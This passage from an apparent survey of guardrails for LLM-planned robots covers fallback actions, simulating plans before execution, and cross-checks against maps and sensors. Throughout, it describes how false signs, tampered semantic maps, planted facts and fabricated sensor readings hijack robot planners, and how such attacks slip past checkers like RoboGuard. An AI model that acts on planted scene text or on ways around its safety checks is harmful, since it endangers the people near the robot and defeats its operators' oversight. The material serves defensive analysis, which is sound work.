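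The better response is to substitute a safe action, in this case putting the pan down on a heatproof surface. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that refusing to act can itself cause harm, as when a driving system refuses to steer while a car approaches an obstacle. Their guardrail allows the planner's action if a monitor predicts that the robot can stay safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes an action from a fallback policy.

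A fallback works only if the robot can still carry it out. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a monitor to recognise the states from which a humanoid can still reach a stable position without falling. By the same principle, a guard on the pick-up skill would stop the robot from lifting the pan unless there is a clear, heatproof place to put it down.

The guardrail must also permit the fallback while it refuses the rest of the plan. SafeGate's permanent halt would prevent the robot from putting the pan down. Chepuri and Srivastava keep emergency actions in a separate policy with narrow conditions on the robot's state. Without these conditions, an attacker could provoke a rejection to trigger the emergency action. The robot should be allowed to put the pan down only on a heatproof surface.

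Replanning can save the task, but a planner that still has the sign in view may propose the same diversion again. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends limiting repeated recovery attempts, which can add wear and delay. Asking a person also takes time, and the robot needs a safe way to wait for the answer, so it makes sense for it to put the pan down before asking.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) arranges the responses in a fixed order: stop, back up to the last state in which a safe action was available, replan, then ask a person to take remote control. The robot moves to the next response only if the previous one fails. Since a safe stop is supposed to be available at all times, the robot would never get past the first response if standing still counted as success. The paper also recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response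 alongside its collision rate, because a robot that stops constantly can have a low collision rate and still be of little use.

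## Simulating a plan before the robot carries it out

It is better to find a problem in a plan before the robot picks up a hot pan than to have the robot stop with the pan in its gripper. Simulation can find such problems early by predicting what each step of the plan will change. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that a check before execution can accept, reject or rank a plan, while a check during execution can stop or adjust a motion.

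Some simulators represent the world as a short list of facts, and others predict a video of the scene. Engineers use them mainly to find plans that would fail. But a plan that follows a false sign may succeed, so simulating it protects the operator only if something checks the predicted outcome for hazards or compares it with the operator's goal.

### Preconditions and effects

In the simplest kind of simulator, each skill has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the robot can use it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Taheri and colleagues tested RuleGraph's longer instructions with these nine skills:

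| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| walk(place) | None | The robot is at the place |
| grab(object) | Hands empty; robot at the object; object can be picked up | The robot holds the object |
| touch(object) | Robot at the object | The object is touched, and clean if the robot holds a cleaning agent |
| open(object) | Robot at the object; object closed | The object is open |
| close(object) | Robot at the object; object open | The object is closed |
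| switchon(object) | Robot at the object; object has a switch | The object is on |
| switchoff(object) | Robot at the object; object has a switch | The object is off |
| putin(object, container) | Robot holds the object and is at the container | The object is in the container; hands empty |
| puton(object, surface) | Robot holds the object and is at the surface | The object is on the surface; hands empty |

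Suppose the hospital robot has to bring a package of medicine and a paper form to Station 101, and the planner outputs a plan to pick up both before leaving the pharmacy desk.

| Step | Action | Result of the check | Predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walk(pharmacy desk) | Pass | At the desk, hands empty |
| 2 | grab(medicine) | Pass | At the desk, holding the medicine |
| 3 | grab(form) | Fail: hands not empty | Unchanged |

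The simulator reports the failure, and the planner can revise the plan to deliver the medicine first and come back for the form. Checking each step takes only a few lookups, so the check is much faster than the model call that produced the plan.

The result depends on how carefully someone wrote the table. With these rules, the robot can open a fridge while holding a mug, and even put the mug into a closed fridge. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) wrote stricter rules for a one-armed robot, which needs a free hand to open something. A plan that picks up the mug before opening the fridge would pass the first set of rules but fail the second.

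### Feasible plans and intended plans

Taheri and colleagues state that their preconditions test physical feasibility, not safety. Because the walk action has no preconditions, a trip to Station 103 passes just as one to Station 101 does. Their simulator rejected impossible actions, but the planner without a guardrail still produced the harmful outcome for all 97 longer instructions.

Chepuri and Srivastava define feasibility separately from safety and authorisation. They write δ(s, a) for the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, and δ(s, a) = ⊥ if the action is impossible. A run is executable if no step gives ⊥. The diverted delivery is executable and safe, but not authorised.

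Some hijacked plans fail, as some of the attacks by Huang and colleagues did. A feasibility check could reject some of these, but most of the plans it stopped would have failed anyway. The check could also help an attacker. If simulator output shows a hijacked planner that a door on the way to Station 103 is locked, the planner can search for another route.

The next table applies four comparisons to three invented plans. In the first, the robot takes the medicine to Station 103. In the second, it delivers to Station 101 but films a private office on the way. In the third, the operator has told it to block a fire exit.

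| What the simulator checks | Wrong station | Filming on the way | Blocked fire exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions only | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Preconditions and physical hazards | Approves | Approves | Rejects |
| Preconditions and the operator's goal | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| Preconditions, the goal and unrequested changes | Rejects | Rejects | Approves |

Catching all three plans requires both the hazard check and the check for unrequested changes. The second check works only if the simulator records camera use as a change. That check also needs a list of acceptable side effects, because even a correct delivery drains the battery and may leave a door open.

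Existing planning software can check whether a plan reaches its goal. In *LOGIV* (2026), a separate validator tests a plan's objects, preconditions, effects and final goal, then reports where and why the plan fails. The system then looks for another plan for the same goal. *VeriGraph* (2024) describes the current and desired scenes as graphs of objects and their relations, and tries each proposed action on the current graph. Either design could catch the wrong destination if the goal came from the operator and text in the corridor couldn't change it.

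### Reach and collision

A list of facts may include that the robot is at a shelf but not whether its arm can reach the top. A geometric check uses the robot's dimensions, the planned motion and the positions of nearby objects. In one of Gauthier and colleagues' scenes, the robot was supposed to put a traffic cone on a large rubbish container, but the simulator rejected the plan because the robot was too short.

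*CoEnv* (2026) describes a collision check for several arms that share a workspace:

1. The software records the angle of every joint at the end of each simulated movement.
2. It fills in the angles between those points. For example, if a joint moves from 20 to 60 degrees, the midpoint is 40 degrees.
3. It calculates the volume that each arm passes through during the movement.
4. If the volumes of two arms overlap, it discards the movement and makes a new plan.

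The arms didn't collide with each other in 100 trajectories on real robots, although the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. This check covers only collisions between the arms, so detecting a person leaning into the workspace would require a different check.

The rule also rejects some movements that would not make the arms collide, because it rejects any two movements whose volumes overlap, even if the arms would pass through the shared space at different times. A geometric check could reject a corridor that is too narrow for the hospital robot, but it would not distinguish the corridor to Station 103 from the one to Station 101 if both are equally wide.

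### A digital copy of the site

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular place. *URoboSim* (2020) describes an early system in which a robot built a virtual scene from the objects it recognised and tried its actions there, using a simplified simulation to save time.

Gauthier and colleagues automated this for scenes that nobody had modelled in advance. Their software takes each object's description, images and measured shape from the semantic map, finds or generates a 3D model, and places it in the simulator. A language model chooses which skills apply to the object, such as opening or slicing. The simulator then runs the plan and reports any failed precondition.

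If the plan runs to the end, another language model judges it. This model receives the operator's request and a list of differences between the scene before and after the plan, but not the planner's explanation. It labels the plan correct, incorrect or unsafe and gives a reason. The planner has up to five rounds of feedback to improve the plan.

The researchers tried this on five tasks with blocks and vegetables, running each task five times per planner. The table gives the share of plans that succeeded in simulation.

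| Planner | First plan | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24% | 88% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 12% |

On the longest task, which needed at least 17 steps, GPT-5 went from no successes to four out of five. Some of the other changes were for safety. In a vegetable preparation task, the judge objected seven times that a knife was too close to a person. The judge also made mistakes, twice rejecting a tower of blocks for not being inside a box, although the request hadn't mentioned putting it there.

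In a separate test, the robot received a misleading request to set off a bomb beside a person. The plan met every precondition and fulfilled the request, but the judge recognised the danger from the predicted outcome. The judge could probably also catch a diversion caused by a sign, since it compares the outcome with the operator's request, but Gauthier and colleagues didn't test that.

They also asked 93 people to predict whether plans would succeed. Some watched a video of the simulated plan, while others saw only the robot's measurements of the scene. The simulation significantly improved predictions for plans with an impossible step, by up to 18%. For plans in which every step worked but the result might be wrong, the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A person watching a simulated trip to Station 103 could likewise miss the problem unless the screen also showed the intended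 destination.

Building a virtual copy of a scene with about 30 objects took around five minutes using ready-made 3D models, or an hour using generated ones. This is practical for a room that rarely changes. In a hospital corridor, someone may move a bed before the copy is finished, so the software would have to update individual objects instead of rebuilding the whole scene. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that many industrial sites lack the detailed digital models that such checks need, so they would have to start from scratch.

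In *CoEnv*, a coding agent writes a complete program for several robot arms, runs it in a simulated copy of their workspace, and revises it until the outcome matches the goal. The simulator models physics, including contact between objects. On five tasks with real robots, the system succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for a version in which a model chose one movement at a time. Both versions used the simulator, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of simulation.

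### Learned simulators

Writing physical rules for cloth, liquids or a moving hand is difficult. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on examples to predict what will follow an action, so engineers don't have to model each object.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this approach in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They fine-tuned the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The fine-tuned model takes the current images from four cameras and a sequence of planned robot positions, and predicts what the cameras will show. The robot model then uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, and the process repeats for eight seconds. People watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

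The team compared these predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real robots, covering eight versions of the robot model and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. The simulator is therefore more useful for choosing between two versions than for estimating how often either will fail.

The researchers also used edited images to search for unsafe behaviour. In one video, the robot reached for a block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. They repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. These robot models produce movements directly, without a written plan that a symbolic simulator could check, so video may be one of the few ways to see a hazard in advance.

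This was a test before deployment, not a guardrail that approves each action. Eight seconds of video would cover only a small part of a hospital delivery, and people had to score every video. The model struggled with contact between small objects and sometimes invented objects. *Safety in Embodied AI* lists invented objects, false spatial relations and violations of physical laws among the general failures of learned simulators.

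Eze and Crick (2026), in *Verify2Act*, used a faster simulator to check plans while a robot was working. It predicts compact numerical descriptions of the scene instead of full images, which takes 0.08 seconds per simulated run compared with 5.1 seconds for an image-based simulator. GPT-4o proposes three plans, the simulator predicts where each would lead, and a critic scores them:

Score = α × goal + (1 − α) × consistency

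Here "goal" is the estimated probability that the final scene satisfies the request, "consistency" measures how plausibly each predicted scene follows from the one before it, and α sets their relative weight. The system accepts the best plan if its score is at least 0.5.

With the simulation check, the robot completed 83.3% of 60 attempts at moving and stacking blocks, compared with 53.3% when it used GPT-4o's first plan. However, GPT-4o's first plan was correct in 93.3% of attempts and the check raised this to 100%, so correcting bad plans explains only about 7 points of the 30-point gain. Most of the gain came from the robot dropping or misplacing fewer blocks, which may have been luck or may mean that the critic chose plans that were easier to carry out. A planning call took 24 seconds with the check and 3.4 seconds without it.

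Two features of this design would need to change before it could serve as a guardrail against hijacking. First, a plan can pass with a poor goal score. If α were 0.5, a plan with a goal score of 0.2 and a consistency score of 0.95 would score 0.575. The goal score should have its own minimum, especially because a sign could mislead GPT-4o into proposing three wrong plans. Second, if no plan passes after two rounds of replanning, the system carries out the best one anyway. That never happened in the robot tests with Eze and Crick's simulator, but it happened for 38% of plans when they substituted an older simulator. A guardrail should instead stop and report the failure.

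A language model can also predict an action's consequences in words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this on simulated household tasks. In their strictest version, a model predicted the risks of each proposed action, and the system blocked those it judged unsafe. A run counted as finished safely only if the simulator could confirm both success and safety.

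| Planner and predictor | Finished, no prediction | Finished, with prediction | Finished safely, no prediction | Finished safely, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.2% | 92.6% | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6% | 77.6% | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7% | 94.2% | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.5% | 94.0% | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Only Gemini clearly benefited from prediction, and average token use rose to 3.15 times its level without it. Making prediction optional didn't solve the problem, because GPT-5.6 Terra never used it in the household tasks. In separate tests on recorded runs, several models missed more risks when they had to predict further ahead.

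Better predictions might not be enough either. On a set of office software tasks, Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text, and its safety score rose by 3.46 points while task completion fell by 10.49. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction may therefore come from interrupting the planner. They also ran each action in an isolated copy of the software to observe its immediate result directly, but violations still occurred later in the task. A robot simulator that checks one action at a time has the same limitation.

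### Differences between the simulation and the real site

Eze and Crick measured how much their simulator's accuracy depended on its input. They trained it entirely on simulated blocks, then used it to rank possible plans for 42 real scenes. With ordinary camera images, it put a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes. When software first estimated the blocks' positions and redrew the scene in the style of the training images, the figure rose to 97.6%. Choosing at random would have given about 6%.

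Redrawing could have a security benefit that the study didn't test. The new image contains only the blocks, so the critic wouldn't see a false sign on the table, although GPT-4o still would. However, if the redrawn scene doesn't fit the camera image closely enough, the system gives the critic the original image. A sign that covered part of a block might cause such a mismatch. Redrawing also works only for blocks lying on the table and would be much harder in a room full of unfamiliar objects.

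Prediction errors can make the guardrail too strict or too lenient. It may block safe deliveries because the simulator makes the floor too slippery, or approve a plan that makes the robot fall because the simulator leaves out a spilled liquid. Engineers can test the real robot to measure how often each kind of error happens, then decide how large a safety margin the robot needs.

A simulator can't correct a false semantic map, even if its physics is perfect. The bomb in Gauthier and colleagues' test was a plastic toy that they had relabeled in the map. The judge treated it as a bomb, and would presumably treat a real hazard as harmless if it were labeled a toy. Their design assumes that nobody has tampered with the labels. If the labels of Stations 101 and 103 were swapped, the simulator would report that the robot had reached Station 101, and the plan would pass the goal check even though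 it led to Station 103.

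## Safety rules that depend on a deceived view of the scene

A false map undermines a formal proof as well as a simulation. RoboGuard's theorem covers only the formulas written for the current scene, and those formulas can refer only to what is in the semantic map. If the map leaves out a person, the robot can drive into that person while following a plan that is provably safe under those formulas.

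### How a person becomes a constraint

The map in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* is a graph whose nodes are either objects, including people, or regions that the robot can drive to. Links show which regions connect and which objects the robot can reach from each region. Each RoboGuard formula must combine one of the robot's skills with something in the graph. In a published example, a person was standing in a region called ground_21, so RoboGuard turned the rule against harming anyone into G ¬goto(ground_21), meaning "never go to ground_21".

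Suppose a hospital has east and west corridors, and one person is in the east corridor. The planner proposes sending the robot there. The table shows what happens with a correct map and with three kinds of error.

| Semantic map | Constraint protecting the person | Trip to the east corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | G ¬goto(east corridor) | Blocked |
| Person missing | None | Approved |
| Person labelled as a coat stand | None | Approved |
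| Person placed in the west corridor | G ¬goto(west corridor) | Approved |

The theorem holds in all four rows, but when there are no constraints, every plan satisfies them and the guarantee protects nobody. The wrong position also keeps the robot from completing some tasks, because RoboGuard would block safe trips to the west corridor. The wrong label also removes a privacy rule, because RoboGuard normally forbids the robot to inspect people but would not forbid it to inspect a person labeled as a coat stand.

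The robot's obstacle sensors might still prevent the collision, since a laser scanner detects a body regardless of its label on the map. But these sensors can't replace other missing constraints. For example, if the map labels an emergency exit as an ordinary wall, the robot can park in front of it without breaking a rule or hitting anything.

### RoboGuard's tests used an honest map

Ravichandran and colleagues state that their method requires an accurate map. They warn that a severely compromised map "would induce safety failures" and that preventing this requires safeguards for perception.

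One real-robot test of RoboGuard shows this dependence without any attack on the map. The planner received a prompt to find a person and collide with them. The map contained no people at the start, so RoboGuard had no constraint to enforce and let the robot explore. Once the robot detected a person and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a constraint and kept the robot away. RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful behaviours in the real-robot tests, but in this one it would have kept treating the robot's movements as harmless exploration if the detector had missed the person.

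The strongest attackers in the simulated tests could read the map and RoboGuard's formulas, but they couldn't change either. Their 5.2% success rate therefore doesn't measure how RoboGuard performs with a false map.

The planner and RoboGuard also use the same map, so a single error can mislead both. An error can enter through the planner's inspect skill, which queries a vision-language model about an object and can update the map with the answer. A false sign in view during an inspection could change that answer.

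### Permission to act in the wrong room

A signed mission also depends on the robot's view of the scene. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that the whole system can fail if the state estimator, the software that works out where the robot is, confuses two rooms.

For example, suppose a mission allows the robot to put down a package of medicine in Room 101. The robot is in Room 103, but the estimator reports Room 101. The signature is valid, the reported room matches the mission, and putting down the package is physically safe, so the action passes both gates. The log will record a correct delivery, and staff may not discover the mistake until someone looks for the medicine.

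AuthGuard-R keeps the estimator separate from the planner, so a hijacked planner can't get approval just by reporting that the robot is in Room 101. This separation is less useful if the estimator works out the robot's location from door numbers, because anyone who can replace a door number could then corrupt the location estimate that the gate relies on.

### Planners act on false facts

A planner that does not follow commands on signs may still rely on a false report of an object's location. In their survey, Liu and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the robot's record of the world separately from attacks through text in the scene. They found more records of defences than of direct attacks in this area, but no shared definition of what the attacker can do.

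In *When State Becomes an Attack Surface*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often planners act on false facts. They assumed that an attacker had compromised one component that reports facts to the planner, such as the map software. The attacker could change only the facts that this component normally reports, not the operator's instruction, the planner or the software that carries out the plan. Each attack had a fixed goal, such as making the robot pick up a tomato when the operator had asked for bread.

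The researchers tested three planners in three simulators covering household tasks, robot-arm manipulation and indoor scenes. They counted only tasks that the robot completed when all its information was true. These made up between 25% and 70% of the tasks, depending on the planner and simulator. The table shows results averaged over the simulators.

| Planner | Plan adopts the attacker's goal | Robot achieves the attacker's goal |
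|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.12% | 45.75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.06% | 46.44% |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 97.04% | 47.77% |

Many hijacked plans failed for ordinary reasons, such as a missing step or an object out of reach, and no guardrail caused the gap between the columns. A more capable robot would probably complete more of these plans.

The researchers also tested false text phrased as direct commands. In the indoor simulator, GPT-5.6-luna adopted the attacker's goal in 6.67% of cases with commands and 47.62% with false facts. For Qwen-3.6-Plus, the rates were 5.83% and 100%. Resistance to planted commands is therefore poor evidence of resistance to planted facts. Training a planner to distrust all such reports wouldn't be a good solution, because the planner needs them to find anything.

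In a demonstration, the operator asked a real humanoid robot to walk a set route and return to its starting point. Given false information about its surroundings, the robot left the route and walked towards a computer. In this test, the planner received no camera images, only a scene description that the researchers wrote by hand. All of the study's success rates likewise measure what happens after false information reaches the planner, not how easily an attacker could get it there.

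Liu and colleagues didn't test any defences. They propose future work on tracking where each fact came from, comparing different kinds of sensor data and verifying actions during execution.

False sensor readings can have a similar effect. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) found that fabricated range readings sent through the robot's internal messaging system produced the attacker's chosen action in every run on the one model tested. A filter for suspicious text didn't inspect these readings, but authenticating messages would have blocked the unauthorised sender.

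### Detection rates and attackers

Maps are often incomplete even when nobody is attacking them. Suppose five people are in a room and the robot detects each one with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it detects all five is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

In the other 23% of such scenes, at least one person has no constraint protecting them. To find all five people in 95% of scenes, the robot would need to detect each person about 99% of the time. With ten people and the original detection rate, it would find everyone in 60% of scenes.

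The errors may not be independent. For example, poor lighting could hide all five people at once. If the robot always found either everyone or no one, it would find all five in 95% of scenes, but in the other 5% it would have no constraints for people.

These calculations are much less useful when there is an attacker. A detection rate of 95% is an average over the scenes tested, but an attacker can look for a scene in which the detector fails and use it repeatedly. If the attacker can reliably hide one of the five people, the probability of finding all five is zero. Changing the map after detection, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, would work even against a perfect detector.

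### Planning with uncertain maps

A probabilistic semantic map keeps track of uncertainty, whereas an ordinary one might record a corridor as empty when the estimated probability is only 90%. In *Optimal Temporal Logic Planning in Probabilistic Semantic Maps*, Fu, Atanasov and colleagues (2015) used such a map to look for plans that complete LTL tasks with high probability. In *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020) included the required probabilities in the mission itself. Their robot chooses movements that reduce its uncertainty about the map until it can meet those requirements.

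Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone is in a corridor, and the robot may enter only if it can reduce this to 2% or less. Its detector misses a person in 20% of looks and never reports a person who isn't there. If the robot looks once and detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 7.9%

This is still above the limit, so the robot moves to another viewpoint and looks again. If it again detects nobody, and the two looks were independent, the chance falls to about 1.7% and the robot can enter. If no better viewpoint is available, the robot has to take another route or abandon the delivery. A stricter limit would require more looks and block more trips.

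The calculation fails if the same cause hides the person both times. If an attacker has made the person invisible to the detector, finding nobody is not evidence that the space is empty. The real chance that someone is there stays at 30% or higher while the map shows 1.7%, and further looks move the map's estimate further from the truth.

The probabilities can also be wrong without an attack. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) notes that map software calculates them with inaccurate models of its sensors. The paper's proposed planner uses conformal prediction, a method for turning uncertain predictions into sets of possible answers. For each part of the map, it keeps every label whose reported probability is at least 1 − ŝ. Engineers calculate ŝ from scenes with known labels so that the sets contain the true labels with a chosen level of confidence.

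In an invented example, the software gives part of a floor an 80% chance of being clear, 15% of having a spill and 5% of having a rug. If ŝ is 0.90, the planner keeps labels with a probability of at least 10%, so a spill remains possible and the robot has to avoid the area. If ŝ is 0.80, the cutoff rises to 20%, only "clear" remains, and the robot may drive across. Requiring greater confidence raises ŝ and leaves more possible labels, which lengthens routes and can close a narrow corridor.

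This method corrects probabilities that are wrong in a consistent way, but it relies on the robot's surroundings resembling the scenes used to set ŝ. An attacker can create a scene that doesn't resemble them. If a false label gets a probability of 99%, the planner may discard the correct label even when its confidence level is set high.

### Treating unknown areas as forbidden

RoboGuard lets a robot explore until it finds something that requires a constraint. A stricter guardrail could forbid every area by default and allow the robot to enter only areas it has observed and found clear. In the real-robot test, this would have kept the robot out of unobserved areas where a person might have been standing.

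It wouldn't help if the detector missed a person in an area the robot had already observed. A false label or position would also go undetected, because the map would have an entry for that area, even though the entry was wrong.

A ban on entering unknown areas would greatly hinder robots that have to search. The safe tasks in RoboGuard's tests included finding a place to sit and locating a lost computer. Under the ban, a robot that started with an empty map could find only objects visible from places it had already cleared. It could look into each new area from the edge before entering, but that would slow the search and fail where a corner or a closed door blocked the view.

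Areas also become unknown again as people move around. Suppose a hospital robot accepts an observation of a corridor only if it is less than a minute old, and a delivery route crosses three corridors. If each corridor has a 90% chance of having a recent observation, independently of the others, all three will have one for about 73% of deliveries. In the other 27%, the robot has to wait, take a detour or look again. A longer time limit would block fewer deliveries but leave more time for someone to walk into a corridor that the map shows as clear.

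An attacker could exploit the rule against entering unseen areas by blocking the robot's view with a trolley. The robot would stay out of the hidden area, but its medicine delivery might be delayed or fail. Staff could reduce delays by letting the robot enter unseen areas slowly, though this would give up some of the rule's protection.

### Giving the checker its own view

The checker can also use a source of information that the planner doesn't. In the attack studied by Liu and colleagues, a false record from one compromised component reached the planner. If the checker used records from a different component, it would compare the hijacked plan with an unaltered map. For example, the planner's map might show an empty corridor while the checker's map showed a person there, so the checker would still have a constraint to enforce.

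Two copies of the map software wouldn't provide this protection if both used the same altered camera image. Separate cameras that share a detector could also miss the same person if the attacker exploited a weakness in that detector. A laser scanner fails in different ways from a camera, but it can't read a door number or detect whether a package contains medicine. The checker would therefore need a suitable second source for each fact its rules depend on.

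Using both sources can also reduce the number of tasks the robot completes. Suppose each source misses 5% of people and wrongly reports a person in 3% of empty corridors, and a cautious checker blocks a trip if either source reports a person. If their errors are independent, both sources miss a person only 0.25% of the time, but at least one raises a false alarm on 5.91% of trips through empty corridors, so the checker blocks nearly twice as many of these trips as it would with one source.

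An attacker has to deceive both sources to hide a person from this checker, but only one to stop the robot with a false report of a person. Blocking trips only when both sources report a person would reduce false alarms to 0.09%, but the checker would then miss almost 10% of people.

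## Cross-checks against maps, other sensors and the robot's own motion

A second source of information protects a robot only if it can contradict the first, and it often can't when a sign is false. If someone screws a false room number onto a hospital door, the camera detects a plate and a laser scanner measures one at the same distance. Both are right, because the plate is there. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes the same limit for cars. A three-dimensional sensor can show that a traffic sign is only a picture in a printed advertisement, but it would not reveal a physical counterfeit put up at the roadside.

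The robot therefore has to check the claim on the sign, and different claims need different evidence.

### Sorting claims by what could refute them

| Claim | What could refute it | When this check fails |
|---|---|---|
| The speed limit here is 80 km/h | A stored map of speed limits | The limit has changed since the last update |
| This is Room 103 | The floor plan and the robot's position | Staff have renumbered the rooms, or the position is wrong |
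| This roof is safe to land on | Depth or laser measurements of the roof | The danger has no height, such as a weak surface |
| Something is blocking the road | Laser measurements of the road | The obstacle is around a bend |
| This marker is 40 metres from the pharmacy desk | The distance the robot has driven | The error builds up slowly |
| Deliveries now go to Station 103 | Only the operator | Nobody can reach the operator |

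Some signs, such as "Road Closed", can mean both that something is blocking the road and that the authorities have forbidden traffic. A laser scanner can check for an obstacle, but an empty road doesn't show that traffic is allowed. The authorities might have closed a bridge because it could collapse, and the scanner would still measure a clear surface.

Sensors are also better at refuting claims of safety than at confirming them. Detecting debris on a roof proves that the roof is a bad place to land, but a roof that sensors show to be flat may still be too weak to hold a drone.

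Extra cameras and scanners do not help with the last row of the table, because nothing in the corridor determines where the operator wants the medicine. Chepuri and Srivastava reject a destination taken from text in a camera image, even if the planner describes it as an update. This is the right default for any claim that only the operator can confirm.

### Comparing a sign with a map

The camera is the only sensor on an automated car that can read traffic signs, as *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out. A map is therefore often the only other source for what a sign should contain. *Automatic Map Update Using Dashcam Videos* (2021) describes how to match the two:

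1. The software detects a sign in the video and estimates its position.
2. It searches the map around that position for a sign of the same type.
3. If it finds one within a set distance, it treats the two as the same sign. The distance allows for errors in both positions.
4. A sign with no match may be new, and a map entry with no sign in view may mean that someone has removed it.

A security check would also compare the contents, such as the number on a speed limit sign. The distance limit needs care indoors. If two hospital doors are 2 metres apart and the limit is 3 metres, a false "103" on the door of Room 101 could match the real Room 103 next door.

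The system was built to keep maps current and was not tested against an attacker. It correctly detected that four signs were gone, and in another comparison it found two new signs and one missing one. It failed to detect a roadworks sign, a type of temporary sign that maps are unlikely to contain. Its reported change-detection accuracy is 85%.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) proposes using detailed maps to defend against attacks on traffic signs, but doesn't test the idea. Permanent signs rarely move, and changing one generally requires official approval, so a map provider could update its records from the authorities' announcements. Cars would still need their cameras for unexpected road conditions and for when map updates are late.

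Tests on production cars have given very different results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign type and car had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a newer attack on commercial systems from leading car brands, with ten drives past each sign. In 97% of runs, the car displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false children-crossing warning. If these cars compared the camera's reading with a stored map, the comparison didn't keep the false sign off the display. The test counted false displays, which are less serious than a car braking to 5 km/h.

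A speed-assistance system that uses both a camera and a map needs a rule for when the two give different speed limits. The next table shows the limit the system would use for each of three invented signs under four possible rules.

| Rule | False 5 on a 100 km/h road | Genuine roadworks 60 on a 100 km/h road | False 100 on a 30 km/h street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera wins | 5 | 60 | 100 |
| Map wins | 100 | 100 | 30 |
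| Lower limit wins | 5 | 60 | 30 |
| Lower limit wins, but the driver must confirm a very large drop | Driver decides | 60 | 30 |

A car that trusts the map ignores both false signs but drives through the roadworks at 100 km/h. The last rule handles all three cases, although an attacker who knew the rule would put up a false 60 instead of a false 5. That would slow traffic but be less dangerous than a car driving very slowly on a fast road. A robot without a driver would have to call a remote operator or slow down gradually instead of asking for the driver's confirmation.

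### Agreement between sensors

In the closed-loop landing test by Burbano and colleagues, the roof with the false sign was strewn with debris. A depth sensor could have shown that the sign was false. For example, the drone might need a 3-by-3-metre area in which nothing rises more than 5 centimetres above the surface. If its software fits a flat plane to the depth measurements and finds debris 20 centimetres high, it rejects the roof. Text painted on the roof has almost no height, so it can't affect this calculation.

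This protection depends on the depth check being able to block an action by itself. In *See&Say* (2026), a delivery drone's vision-language model receives five colour images, five depth maps and an overlay that marks safe and unsafe ground, then decides whether the landing pad is safe. The depth maps and overlay may well improve its judgement in ordinary use. But because the same model interprets all these inputs, it could follow a sign in the colour images despite the depth data. In Burbano and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed a sign even though it had recognised the risk of collision.

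Comparing two models that process the same image is a weaker check. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compares a model that draws boxes around objects with one that traces their outlines. If a specially designed pattern causes an error in only one of them, their outputs conflict. The check misses an ordinary fake sign because both models correctly detect a sign and their outputs agree.

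*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a check that scores how well a robot model's written reasoning agrees with its instruction. When an attacker swapped the object named in the reasoning, the check had an AUC of 0.996, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With random noise in the camera image, the AUC was 0.463, because the noise had shifted both sides of the comparison in the same way.

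*Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), which covers a driving-model challenge, recommends checking recognised text across camera views and types of sensor. This could expose text inserted into one camera's video feed. Extra cameras would not help against a physical roadside sign, because they would capture the same words from another angle.

### Consistency over time

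A system can also check whether an object moves over time as its label would suggest. PercepGuard, introduced by Man and colleagues in 2023, does this with video. A detector draws a box around the object in each frame, and a small neural network predicts the object's type from how the box moves and changes size. If the detector labels something a pedestrian but the box moves like a car, PercepGuard reports an attack. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard on 147 manipulated sequences, compared with 0.812 to 0.834 for the paper's own method. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

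*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) uses each car's earlier motion to predict where it should be, then compares the prediction with the detector's output from laser data. The prototype detected fake cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, running 41 times a second. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier on consistency between cameras with overlapping views and between successive images.

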